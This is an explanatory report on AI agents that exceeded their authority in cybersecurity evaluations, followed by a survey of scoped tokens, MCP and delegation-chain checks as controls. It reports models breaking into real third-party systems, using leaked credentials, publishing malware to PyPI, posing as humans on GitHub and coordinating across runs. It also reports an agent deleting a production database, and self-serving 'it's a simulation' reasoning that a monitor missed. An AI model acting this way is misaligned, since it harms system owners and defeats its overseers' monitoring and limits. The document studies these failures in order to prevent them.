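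The experiment compared the unmodified transcript with three edited versions. One added a domain registration record showing that the company's business was years old. Another added a banner to the output of the company's own system stating that access was not permitted. The last added a note to the user's turn, where the operator's instructions appear, that prohibited access more forcefully.

| What Anthropic added | Only read public pages or user data | Wrote data, tried to bypass a login or scanned the system | Any action against the company |
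|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | About 69% |
| Registration record | 50% | 16.7% | About 67% |
| Banner denying permission | 20.8% | 2.1% | About 23% |
| Operator's prohibition | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 48, so each version probably had 48 reruns. If so, the registration record changed the outcome of one rerun. Anthropic had expected the record to make no difference, because the model had already written that the company was real.

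The banner cut the more aggressive actions to a tenth of their previous rate. Much of the remaining activity was mild, such as browsing public pages, which the company presumably lets anyone do. The 69% in unmodified reruns also includes visits to public pages, so it is not a rate of unauthorised access.

The operator's note worked better than the banner, even though the banner appeared to come from the company, the only party that could have consented to the attack. Opus 4.7 may give more weight to its operator than to a system's owner. But the note was also more strongly worded and appeared in a different part of the transcript, so the experiment does not show which of these differences mattered.

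Anthropic also interrupted the transcript at various points to question the model. Opus 4.7 said in 89% of answers that the company was real and operating. When asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it said yes in 75% of answers and was unsure in the rest. When the researchers then asked who had granted that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it did not have permission.

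In one of these exchanges, Opus 4.7 first put the probability that it was authorised at 95%, reasoning that taking part in an exercise with a defined target was itself the authorisation. After the further question, it said it should have stopped as soon as it reached a real production system, and listed the account deletion among the things it should not have done.

Without prompting, Opus 4.7 used its written reasoning to question who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns. It could apparently work out that nobody had authorised it, but it rarely checked unless someone asked.

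The follow-up question was leading, however, because it mentioned a real company's production system and asked what the model should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant of permission. Anthropic warns that the wording of its questions affected the answers. The 100% figure is good evidence that Opus 4.7 would accept the point when someone raised it, but poor evidence that the model already knew it.

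When the researchers asked more openly what the system was, the model on average gave a 47% probability that it belonged to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% that it was built for the exercise, and 25% that it belonged to an unrelated company. An arrangement could have made the attack legitimate, but the model had seen no evidence of one. The 25% chance it gave to attacking an unrelated company was far too high to justify deleting somebody's account.

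### What reruns of one incident cannot show

The experiment supports the conclusion that clear statements about permission changed what Opus 4.7 did in this situation, and that further evidence that the company was real did not. All 48 reruns started from the same history, which included a coincidence of names and a long, unsuccessful attack, so they do not show how often the model would attack strangers in other exercises.

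A rate of 0% also does not rule out occasional failures. If the true failure rate were 6%, 48 independent reruns would still produce no failures about one time in twenty (0.94^48 ≈ 0.05). The editing adds further uncertainty because the model may behave differently when a simulated tool responds in a way the real system would not.

An instruction can also become less effective as a run goes on. Anthropic tested this with Mythos 5 by inserting a reminder that only the hosts, services and accounts explicitly named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, the model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns, but this fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder and to 40% after three turns.

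Anthropic saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 incident, so the operator's note may have worked partly because it was recent. Opus 4.7 had taken about 1,800 actions since its original prompt by the time it found the real company. But a limit in the original prompt might have kept the model from taking that course at all, and the reruns did not test this.

Not every Claude model behaved like Opus 4.7. Anthropic had nine models continue from the moment the real company first appeared. On the next turn, Opus 4.7 held back in about 17% of reruns, compared with about 82% for the newer Mythos 5.1. These were single turns that followed another model's actions, and Mythos 5.1 might never have reached that point by itself.

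### Leaked credentials and a password in a file

Within about 30 actions, Mythos 5 had credentials from inside its exercise that gave it a route to the real internet. Finding and using credentials is a normal part of capture the flag, so the model could reasonably use them within the exercise. But the credentials' technical reach went beyond what Anthropic or Irregular had intended.

The model then published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, using an account it had registered with a disposable email address. According to Anthropic, PyPI removed the package in under an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. The company believes all of them belonged to security vendors that check new packages. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials during installation, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the vendor's live database.

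PyPI had issued the model's account through ordinary registration, but presumably did not allow it to be used for publishing malware. The security vendor had not offered its credentials to anyone. Using them is the same violation as Request 3 in the libfoo example.

Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and assumed that it had permission, whereas Mythos 5 kept concluding that nothing was real. Mythos 5 noticed that PyPI's protection against automated registration "smells like the REAL internet", and in its next step it wrote that uploading the package to the real registry would not be okay. It then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each tool output in isolation, judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly identified evidence of real systems in about 1% of its actions.

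Anthropic reran the evaluation from the point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. When Anthropic added evidence that the system was real, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as before. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when Anthropic added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

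A model that believes everything is simulated concludes, like one that believes the organisers have made an arrangement, that it is permitted to attack the systems it can reach. If the evaluator had built all of those systems, the evaluator could have permitted attacks on them.

The early Opus 4.6 checkpoint accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised this and tried to abandon the task before it had entered anyone's system. The command for abandoning the task failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software, and the model tried seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it explored the network and found a third party's machine containing a file with a password. It used the password to get administrator access, collected more credentials, changed the system's settings and read one person's personal information.

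Designers of these exercises often hide passwords for players to find, so this one may have looked like a clue. Players can fairly assume they may use a password that an evaluator plants on its own machine, but not one on someone else's machine, though the two files may look identical. The checkpoint never questioned in its reasoning whether it was authorised, and in every answer the researchers sampled, it told them it was authorised.

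The internal research model also lost its target, which shut down automatically after 24 hours. It decided that neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets and used tokens and passwords to enter one. Even if they had been, nobody had assigned those targets to the model. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, but when Anthropic reran that moment, the model backed away within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

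In another experiment, Anthropic gave the research model a command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and promised not to penalise it for using it. The model always used the command within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This result and the Opus 4.6 checkpoint's eight attempts to stop suggest that a working way to end the task might have prevented at least two of the four incidents.

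### Why Anthropic revised its July account

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones because they had been told they had no internet access. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, its most recent, had stopped by itself.

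Anthropic had moved away from this view by 31 August, when its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified two failings in the models as well as the operational ones. The September assessment describes the models' failings as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm.

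Anthropic changed its account because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic reported this as the model's belief. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis, and that it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly. Later reruns and questions gave it reasons for doubt. For example, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described their question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise.

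The revision affects Opus 4.7 less. Anthropic still thinks the model generally believed it had permission, but criticises it for failing to check. The September assessment treats the Mythos 5 incident as the most worrying because of how that model reasoned, although the July account described Opus 4.7's attack as having the most serious impact.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, and the only incident transcript it has released is Mythos 5's. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff. The initial agreement, which Anthropic announced in September, runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026.

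### AISI's tests with deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a related incident in the last week of July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, for 122 runs in all. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

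AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It wrote in its technical report that the incident was "not due to sandbox escape" (quoted in Willison, 2026). AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and Willison was not surprised that agents under these conditions attacked real targets.

The most serious run began with a coincidence much like the one that misled Opus 4.7. Gooding recounts in *UK Cyber Test*, drawing on the technical report, that Mythos 5 searched the internet for terms from the fictional scenario and found an unrelated software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It wrongly concluded that compromising the project would get it into the simulated network. The agent opened GitHub accounts under invented identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to accept malicious code, but the maintainer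 refused.

In another run, Mythos 5 posted a GitHub token publicly. Agents in other runs found the token and took over the account it belonged to, and agents left each other instructions in a shared repository. GitHub later suspended the account, and Mythos 5 appealed while posing as a human.

AISI also found that one agent had left instructions for others to reuse accounts it had created. As with the copied token in Request 4, this meant that runs AISI had intended to keep separate could affect one another. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' activity had broken its terms of service.

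AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases. Mythos 5 was also the most aggressive model tested in Anthropic's later simulations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because their training has improved or because they recognise that they are being evaluated.

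### Whether silence can grant permission

AISI had not specifically told its agents to avoid real people or restrict their internet use. AISI explains that it had not previously been clear that such instructions were needed for models with alignment training, which teaches them to act as their developers intend. Anthropic's prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag, and in July the company pointed out that a capture-the-flag exercise is by design an instruction to attack another system.

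An agent sometimes has permission to do things its instructions don't mention. No evaluator lists every command an agent may run, and an evaluator who supplies a machine full of tools presumably expects the agent to use them. AISI's agents did not need separate approval for each tool they downloaded. If Opus 4.7 had attacked a spare server belonging to Irregular, much of the fault would have been in the prompt, which left the task limits unclear.

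But an evaluator's explicit instructions cannot authorise an agent to act on other people's systems, as in Request 3, so its silence cannot either. If Anthropic had named the company in the prompt and told Opus 4.7 to attack it, the attack would still have been unauthorised, because the company had not agreed. An agent may act on somebody else's system only if the owner has consented and the evaluator has made the action part of the task.

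An evaluator can get that consent by asking the owner in advance, as security firms do before testing a client's defences. Opus 4.7 imagined roughly this arrangement.

An owner's silence also permits little. A company that puts a website on the internet invites visitors to read its public pages, and GitHub invites developers to propose changes to each other's code. These invitations don't cover deleting a user's account or hiding malware in a proposed change. Some of the systems that Claude models entered had weak passwords or accepted requests without a login, but an owner's carelessness about security does not give others permission to enter.

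An agent often cannot tell who owns a system. That is a good reason for it to stop and ask, if it has somebody to ask. It is also a reason for evaluators, who know which systems belong to the exercise, to name the permitted ones beforehand so that the agent doesn't have to guess.

### Anthropic's rules for evaluation partners

In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, tests should run in a sandbox without internet access that connects only to the model, with the keys for that connection kept outside it. The organisations should check this configuration before every evaluation. Before they begin, they should also confirm that the task has a solution and have the model, under close supervision, look for ways out of the sandbox.

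Every prompt should state what is in and out of scope, including the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. Anthropic asks partners to phrase these boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access".

The difference between telling a model that it has no internet access and instructing it not to access the internet matters most when the evaluator has made a mistake about the environment. A model that believes it has no access can infer that any website it reaches must be part of the exercise, which helps to justify using it. An instruction not to access the internet still applies if somebody has left a connection open, so a model that discovers the connection has a reason to stop.

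Models can still argue their way around an instruction. In simulated tests designed to bring out biased reasoning, Anthropic recorded the argument that publishing a package to a registry "isn't really 'attacking' the registry". A prompt that lists the permitted systems and excludes everything else leaves less room for such arguments than one that lists prohibited acts. The reminder that Anthropic tested on Mythos 5 took this form and also covered accounts, so it would have ruled out using the vendor's leaked credentials or the password that the Opus 4.6 checkpoint found. The August rules do not specifically mention credentials that a model finds during a test.

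Anthropic also built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 22% for Opus 4.7. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models acted harmfully only when they wrote, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The rates are therefore probably lower in ordinary evaluations, but the models did not reliably stay within clearly stated limits.

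Evaluators can also write the wrong limits. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs at AISI, according to Gooding, a mistake in the prompt put the intended entry point out of bounds, leaving the model no permitted way to finish. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, though some of its agents broke rules even with correct instructions. To reduce this pressure, Anthropic requires partners to confirm that a task is solvable.

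Under the August rules, a monitor that knows the task limits should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during a test, and end any run that exceeds those limits. Software can then enforce the written limits, provided that the monitor judges correctly. When Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning about a simulation led it to classify them as permitted. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

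Systems that receive credentials do not check the agent's prompt, so a limit written there can stop an action only if the model obeys it or a monitor intervenes in time. The security vendor's database would have accepted the leaked credentials whatever task limits Anthropic had written for Mythos 5.

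## Issuing a token for one task

A receiver gets the agent's token but not its prompt. An evaluator can therefore have the receiver check some of the task's limits by giving the agent a token that allows only what the task needs and expires soon afterwards. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live data, which showed how much can depend on such limits.

### A token for domain names that could delete a database

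PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of its system for trying out changes. The company's founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then used a single request to delete the production database, which held the data PocketOS's customers were using.

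Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where PocketOS offers its services. He writes that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes, and that he would never have stored it had he known. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's programming interface carried out the request because it came with a valid token, as it would have for an automated deployment script. The token gave access to everything in the account, the broadest level Railway offers.

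The two accounts disagree about whether Crane could have chosen a safer token. Crane says that every Railway token is "effectively root", or unrestricted. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway had not made it obvious which one to pick. Railway's *Public API* documentation lists three kinds that users can create in the dashboard, covering an account, a workspace or one environment of a project. Crane's claim therefore seems too broad, because a token can be limited to one environment. He does seem to be right that a token can't be limited to particular operations, since the documentation lists no way to restrict these tokens to changing domains, for example. If the domains belonged to the production environment, a token for that environment alone could presumably have deleted its database too.

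PocketOS owned the data and the token, so it had the right to permit the deletion, but it had not. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Models' explanations of their own actions are not very reliable. Still, a token limited to staging would have made that guess much less dangerous.

Railway later recovered the data. It also changed its API so that deleted volumes can be recovered for 48 hours, as was already possible in the dashboard, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). This makes a mistaken deletion less harmful, but it doesn't reduce what the token permits.

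### How a client gets a scoped token

OAuth is the usual standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. It involves a client (here, the software that runs the agent), an authorisation server that issues tokens, and a receiver. For the libfoo download, the process could work as follows.

1. The client contacts the package repository without a token. The repository refuses, and its reply can name the token scope that the request needs, such as reading packages.
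2. The client asks the authorisation server for a token with that scope and names the repository as the receiver.
3. The authorisation server decides what to grant. It may ask a user for consent or apply a policy that the evaluator has written, and it can grant less than the client requested.
4. It issues a signed token that states the granted scope, the audience and the expiry time.
5. The repository checks the token and compares each request with what the token allows.

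The client can request any scope, so protection depends on which scopes the authorisation server grants and whether the receiver checks requests against them. For example, according to Railway's *Scopes and User Consent*, if an application requests administrator access on behalf of someone who is only a workspace member, the token gives it a member's access, and only to the workspaces or projects that the person selects. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that the receiver is responsible for enforcing the granted scopes. If the receiver ignores them, a narrow token allows as much access as a broad one.

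Agents often discover partway through a task that they need another permission. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data, handles this with a procedure called step-up authorisation. The receiver refuses the request with an "insufficient_scope" error and names the scopes it requires. The client then asks for a new token covering those scopes and the ones it requested earlier.

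Over a long run, the token can therefore come to cover far more than the current step needs. Under the specification, clients should retry only a few times, which prevents endless requests but does not limit the token's scope. Limiting the scope depends on the authorisation server being able to refuse additions. If the server approves every addition automatically, the agent in effect chooses its own scope.

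A lost token is less useful to whoever finds it if it expires soon. Access tokens from Railway's OAuth login expire after an hour, according to Railway's guide for agents, so a copy left in a file would be useless the next day. The token that the PocketOS agent found, by contrast, was long-lived. A client can also receive a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens, and leaving that in the same file would undo much of the benefit of a short lifetime. An hour is also long enough for an agent to do damage, since the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

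### Naming the receiver and the package

A scope such as "read packages" does not specify which repository the token is for. Resource indicators, which the IETF defined in RFC 8707 (2020), let the client name the intended receiver when it requests a token. The authorisation server can then restrict the token's audience to that receiver.

A client may not notice that it has received a token for the wrong receiver. According to IETF's *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2026), a draft proposal, a token's audience value does not reliably show whether the token is valid for the resource the client wanted, particularly when several resources share an authorisation server. The draft would address this by having the authorisation server name the resource in its reply.

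An audience restriction still lets the agent read every package in the intended repository. RFC 9396 (2023) defines Rich Authorization Requests, which carry structured authorisation details, according to the summary in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026). The evaluator's client could use these details to request permission to download only version 2.1 of the package libfoo. The authorisation server and the repository would both have to support them, so the evaluator cannot introduce them alone.

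*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* also raises a harder case, in which an authorised request returns something new. For example, an agent allowed to create a virtual machine might receive a login for it. The original token covers creating the machine, but somebody still has to decide what the agent may do with the login.

### What MCP requires of receivers

Under MCP, a tool's provider runs a server that acts as the receiver, and an authorisation server issues the tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The current version of the specification, dated 28 July 2026, requires clients to name the intended server when they request a token, using the parameter from RFC 8707, even if the authorisation server does not support that parameter. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires MCP servers to reject any token not issued specifically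 for them, but short token lifetimes are only recommended.

MCP servers must also not pass a client's token on to another service. Suppose an agent searches the package repository through an MCP server. The agent sends the MCP server a token made for that server. To query the repository, the MCP server needs a separate token from the authorisation server that the repository trusts.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for this rule. If the MCP server forwarded the agent's token, the repository's log might attribute the request to the wrong party, which would make an incident harder to investigate. Someone with a stolen token could also take data through the server. A receiver further along might wrongly treat the token as already validated by the MCP server.

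The rule keeps the two tokens separate but does not limit the second to the permissions of the first. An MCP server might accept a read-only token from the agent while holding a token that can write to the repository. The read-only limit then holds only if the server rejects the agent's write requests. The server is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, which had more authority than the users it served.

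Many tools fall outside these rules. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes authorisation optional. Under the specification, servers that exchange text directly with a program on the same machine should take their credentials from the local environment instead of using the OAuth procedure. A coding agent's local tools may therefore depend on stored credentials much like the one Crane's agent found.

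### A coarse and a narrow token for libfoo

The evaluator's original token for the libfoo task is coarse. A narrow alternative might look like this.

| Claim | Coarse token | Narrow token |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The evaluator's login service | The evaluator's login service |
| Subject | Agent run 17 | Agent run 17 |
| Audience | The package repository | The package repository |
| Expiry | 18:00 today | 15 minutes after issue |
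| Token scope | Read and write packages | Read packages |
| Authorisation details | None | Download libfoo, version 2.1 |

The repository in the original example offered no read-only scope. For the narrow token to work, the repository's owner would have to add one and make the software check each request against the package and version in the token. If the repository enforced the scope but ignored the authorisation details, the agent could still read every package.

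| Request | With the coarse token | With the narrow token |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Download libfoo 2.1 | Accepted | Accepted |
| 2. Write a file to the repository | Accepted | Refused |
| 3. Read another company's data with a found token | Accepted if the found token still works | Accepted if the found token still works |
| 4. Repeat the download from another run | Accepted until 18:00 | Accepted for up to 15 minutes |
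| 5. Download libfoo 2.1 to extract a forbidden answer | Accepted | Accepted |

Issuing a token for one task helps most clearly in Request 2. A read-only token would also have stopped OpenAI's agents from writing their first notes with the shared repository credential, although they later built a message board without any credential.

Narrowing the evaluator's token has no effect on request 3, which does not involve that token. The other company could have protected itself by issuing narrow, short-lived tokens, since any token the agent found might then have expired or been of little use.

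For Request 4, the shorter lifetime leaves less time to use a copied token, but the repository still accepts the copy until it expires. Request 5 succeeds because the agent downloads exactly the package and version that the token specifies.

Narrow tokens can also block requests that the evaluator would have allowed. Suppose libfoo needs a second package, libbar, to run. The agent may discover this only after downloading libfoo, and the narrow token does not cover libbar. According to Zhou and Zhang, this problem arises because an agent's plan is often incomplete when the agent receives its authority, so the first grant has to leave room for useful discovery while limiting what can follow.

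In an evaluation, such a refusal can spoil the result, because evaluators learn little about the agent's ability from a run that fails for lack of libbar. It might also make the agent behave worse. OpenAI's agents used their message board mostly for tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved, and the PocketOS agent searched for a token after a credential mismatch. An evaluator who issues narrow tokens should therefore give the agent a way to ask for more access or report that it is stuck.

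### Choosing token scopes from a task description

Writing a separate set of permissions for each task takes work, so researchers have tried to automate the choice. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) proposes an authorisation server that analyses the meaning of a task and issues a token with only the scopes the task needs. The paper also introduces ASTRA, a dataset for testing whether a model can match tasks to scopes. ASTRA uses configurations of real MCP servers and includes both suitable and unsuitable scope requests for a given task. Models showed promise at this matching but had clear limitations, particularly on tasks that need many scopes, which are also the most tedious for a person to write permissions for.

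A task may not have a single narrowest permission for the model to find. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined permission catalogues from Google and Microsoft. Google's catalogue covers 517 programming interfaces and lists the scopes that authorise each method. Where it lists several, any one is enough, and Google leaves the choice to the developer. The paper describes pairs of permissions in which each is sufficient for a task and cannot be narrowed, and neither includes the other. Microsoft gives both permissions in one such pair the same privilege rating.

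In the libfoo example, one scope might allow reading every package, while another allows reading and writing libfoo alone. Either would permit the download. The evaluator should prefer the read-only scope if tampering with libfoo is the main worry, and the libfoo-only scope if other packages contain secrets. A model given only the task description cannot determine which risk matters more. The paper's tasks were generated from the catalogues, so its results do not show how often real agents face such choices.

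People can write the permissions instead. In the experiment in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), reviewers specified the permitted actions and resources for each task, and the model could not write or expand these permissions. The service checked each requested action and resource before carrying out the request. When it refused, the agent got a separate step to recover.

Issuing a token for one task seems to suit evaluations, since evaluators ought to write down the task limits anyway. The main disadvantage is that people can set those limits wrongly. At AISI, a prompt mistakenly put the intended entry point out of bounds. If AISI had written the same mistake into a token, even an agent prepared to ignore the prompt could not have used that token to take the intended route.

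A third approach is to train the agent that delegates work. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a task in which a main agent has to decide whether a reported boundary change is justified, and delegates the satellite images, survey measurements and legal definition to three subagents. The trained model gave each subagent much narrower access to tools and files than the untrained model did, and still completed the task. This is a single illustrative case, so it doesn't provide an error rate. Because the main agent sets the limits, they protect against a subagent's mistakes but not against a main agent that tries to get more access.

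### Whether permissions can express a task

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, object that narrower scopes cannot solve the basic problem, because a scope covers a kind of operation, such as transferring money, but not its details. If a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the bank can only check whether the agent may make transfers. A $500 limit would be safer but would still let the agent send $499.

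Adding more scopes does not help much, because there are too many possible combinations of amount and recipient to give each its own scope. Some details are also unknown when the task starts. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a quarter of their card balance, and nobody can put that amount in a token before looking up the balance. Rich Authorization Requests can carry exact values, but Sharma and colleagues argue that each call would then need its own approval. Users who get many approval requests tend to switch on automatic approval.

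*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) agrees that a natural-language prompt is not an adequate security control, and proposes translating the user's instructions into structured permissions that a machine can enforce and a person can audit. It separates task scoping, which specifies the actions or workflows an agent may carry out, from resource scoping. This is enough for many tasks. In the libfoo task, for example, the action, package and version are known in advance, and they describe nearly everything the repository needs to check.

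Sharma and colleagues' own system, PAuth, extends structured permissions to details that emerge during the task. In their main example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from a Chase account.

1. The user approves the task, and both banks receive its text.
2. Chase uses a language model to translate the task into code, and derives a rule from it. The recipient must be Citi, and the amount must be the balance reported by Citi, divided by four.
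3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi replies with $400 and signs a record of where the figure came from.
4. The agent sends Chase the payment request together with the signed record. Chase allows a payment of $100 to Citi, but blocks a payment of $101 or one to anybody else.

The language model does only the translation, and ordinary software checks each call against the resulting rule. If the translation is wrong, PAuth will usually block a legitimate call, because it refuses every call that no rule permits.

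The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks, including banking, travel and shopping, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a budget check. PAuth blocked all 634. If these calls were a random sample of what a misbehaving agent might try, zero failures would suggest a true failure rate below about 0.5%. But the researchers constructed the calls themselves, so the rate could be higher against an agent looking for a gap.

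How often PAuth interrupted tasks depended heavily on how users worded them. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to include every necessary detail, PAuth let all 100 proceed without interruption. With the original wording, it let 71 proceed and stopped to ask the user in the other 29. One original task asked the agent to add a new colleague to the "necessary" Slack channels, while the rewritten version named the colleague and the channels. Stopping to ask about the original version was reasonable, since the server had no way to determine which channels the user meant. But an evaluation that runs overnight may have nobody available to answer, and the run would then fail.

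The translation cost $0.002 to $0.038 per task on average, depending on the model and the kind of task. A larger obstacle is that every participating server must be able to interpret the task and check signed records from the other servers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could do this for websites that don't want to change their own software.

PAuth would handle the first two libfoo requests well, but it does not solve Request 4. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that it authorises an agent, not a particular session, so an agent could repeat in one session a call authorised in another unless the server kept sessions apart.

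Request 5 is difficult for any system of this kind because a rule derived from the evaluator's task must allow the download, and the forbidden step that follows involves no request to a server.

IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), an early draft, proposes binding tokens to specific tasks and declared purposes. The libfoo token could then state that the agent may download the package only to install it. This would record more clearly what the evaluator had permitted and make it harder for the agent to claim a misunderstanding. But the repository could only check that the token declared an acceptable purpose, not that the agent kept to it. An evaluator worried about Request 5 would do better to remove the answer from the package before the exercise begins.

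## Checking the chain of delegation behind a token

A narrow token limits what one agent can do, but agents often split a task among themselves. Suppose a coordinating agent receives the libfoo task and starts a subagent to do the download. The repository then gets a request from a program the evaluator has never dealt with. To establish that the subagent acts on the evaluator's authority, the repository has to check each delegation from the evaluator to the subagent.

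Details easily get lost when one agent delegates to another. As Surapani and colleagues describe, a main agent may give a subagent only a partial description of the user's task, and the subagent may then call a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs in but not the user.

### Conditions for a valid chain

A chain of delegation starts with a principal p₀ and passes through agents p₁ to pₙ. Let gᵢ be the grant that pᵢ₋₁ makes to pᵢ, and A(gᵢ) the set of actions it permits. The chain is valid at time t if it meets four conditions.

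1. The first grantor held the authority it passed on. If H(p₀) is the set of actions that p₀ is entitled to permit, then A(g₁) lies within H(p₀).
2. The holder of the authority made each grant and had permission to do so. A coordinating agent that may use a token but not share it cannot validly start a chain of subagents.
3. Each grant lies within the one before it.
4. Every grant is still in force. It has not expired and nobody has revoked it.

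As a formula:

Valid(g₁, …, gₙ, t) ⇔ A(gₙ) ⊆ … ⊆ A(g₁) ⊆ H(p₀), and for every i: Made(pᵢ₋₁, gᵢ) ∧ MayDelegate(pᵢ₋₁, gᵢ) ∧ InForce(gᵢ, t)

A request is within the delegated authority if the chain is valid, pₙ sends the request, and the action belongs to A(gₙ).

Several recent designs use similar lists of checks. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) requires that every grant has a valid signature, that each step passes on the same or narrower permissions, that no link has expired or been revoked, and that the chain leads back to a trusted starting point.

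A small error in the narrowing check can make it ineffective. *NostrAgent* (2026) checks seven properties at each hop, including whether the child's resources are a subset of the parent's, but treats an empty list of resources as unrestricted. Suppose the evaluator limits the coordinating agent to libfoo, and the coordinating agent gives the subagent a grant with an empty list. The grant passes the check because an empty set is a subset of every set. The subagent can then give a third agent access to every package, because its own grant has no restriction to exceed. Every hop passes the check, but the third agent has far more access than the evaluator gave. *NostrAgent* acknowledges that an unrestricted hop in the middle of a chain removes the earlier limits.

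Checking the chain can show who signed the first grant, but not whether that person was entitled to permit the action. That depends on who owns the resource and what the owner has agreed to, which the receiver has to get from its own records.

### What OAuth Token Exchange records

OAuth has a standard way to show in a token that one party is acting for another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) defines a request in which a client gives an authorisation server one or two existing tokens and asks for a new one. For the libfoo task, it could work like this.

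1. The coordinating agent sends the evaluator's token as the subject token, which identifies the party it acts for. It sends its own token as the actor token, which identifies the party that will act.
2. The server validates both. The evaluator's token may contain a claim called may_act that names the coordinating agent as someone who may act for the evaluator, and the server can use this to decide whether to allow the exchange.
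3. The server issues a new token. Its subject is still the evaluator, and a claim called act names the coordinating agent as the current actor.
4. The subagent later exchanges that token for one of its own. The act claim now names the subagent, and a further act claim nested inside it names the coordinating agent.

If the client sends no actor token, the new token names only the evaluator, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation.

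The nested claims record earlier actors, but the standard treats these as "informational only". The receiver must base its decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. If a repository's operator distrusts a coordinating agent, the repository therefore has no standard way to refuse a subagent's request because that agent appears earlier in the chain. The history is still useful afterwards for finding out which agents handled the task.

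*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) also points out that recording a chain of delegation does not narrow the access passed along it. An authorisation server may issue a narrower token at each exchange, but RFC 8693 does not require it to. In the standard's own example of delegation, the new token has the same scope as the user's original token and expires about 59 minutes later than the original does. Withdrawing the original token does not automatically withdraw the new one, because the exchange creates no lasting link between them.

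The draft standard *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) observes that RFC 8693 gives no common rules for extending or validating a chain over several exchanges. It proposes that the authorisation server either vouch for the chain itself or require each agent to sign a proof of its own step. Signed proofs would make it much harder to fake a step, but the draft leaves it to local policy to determine what each agent may do. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards also lack a consistent way to represent delegated actors across different types of token.

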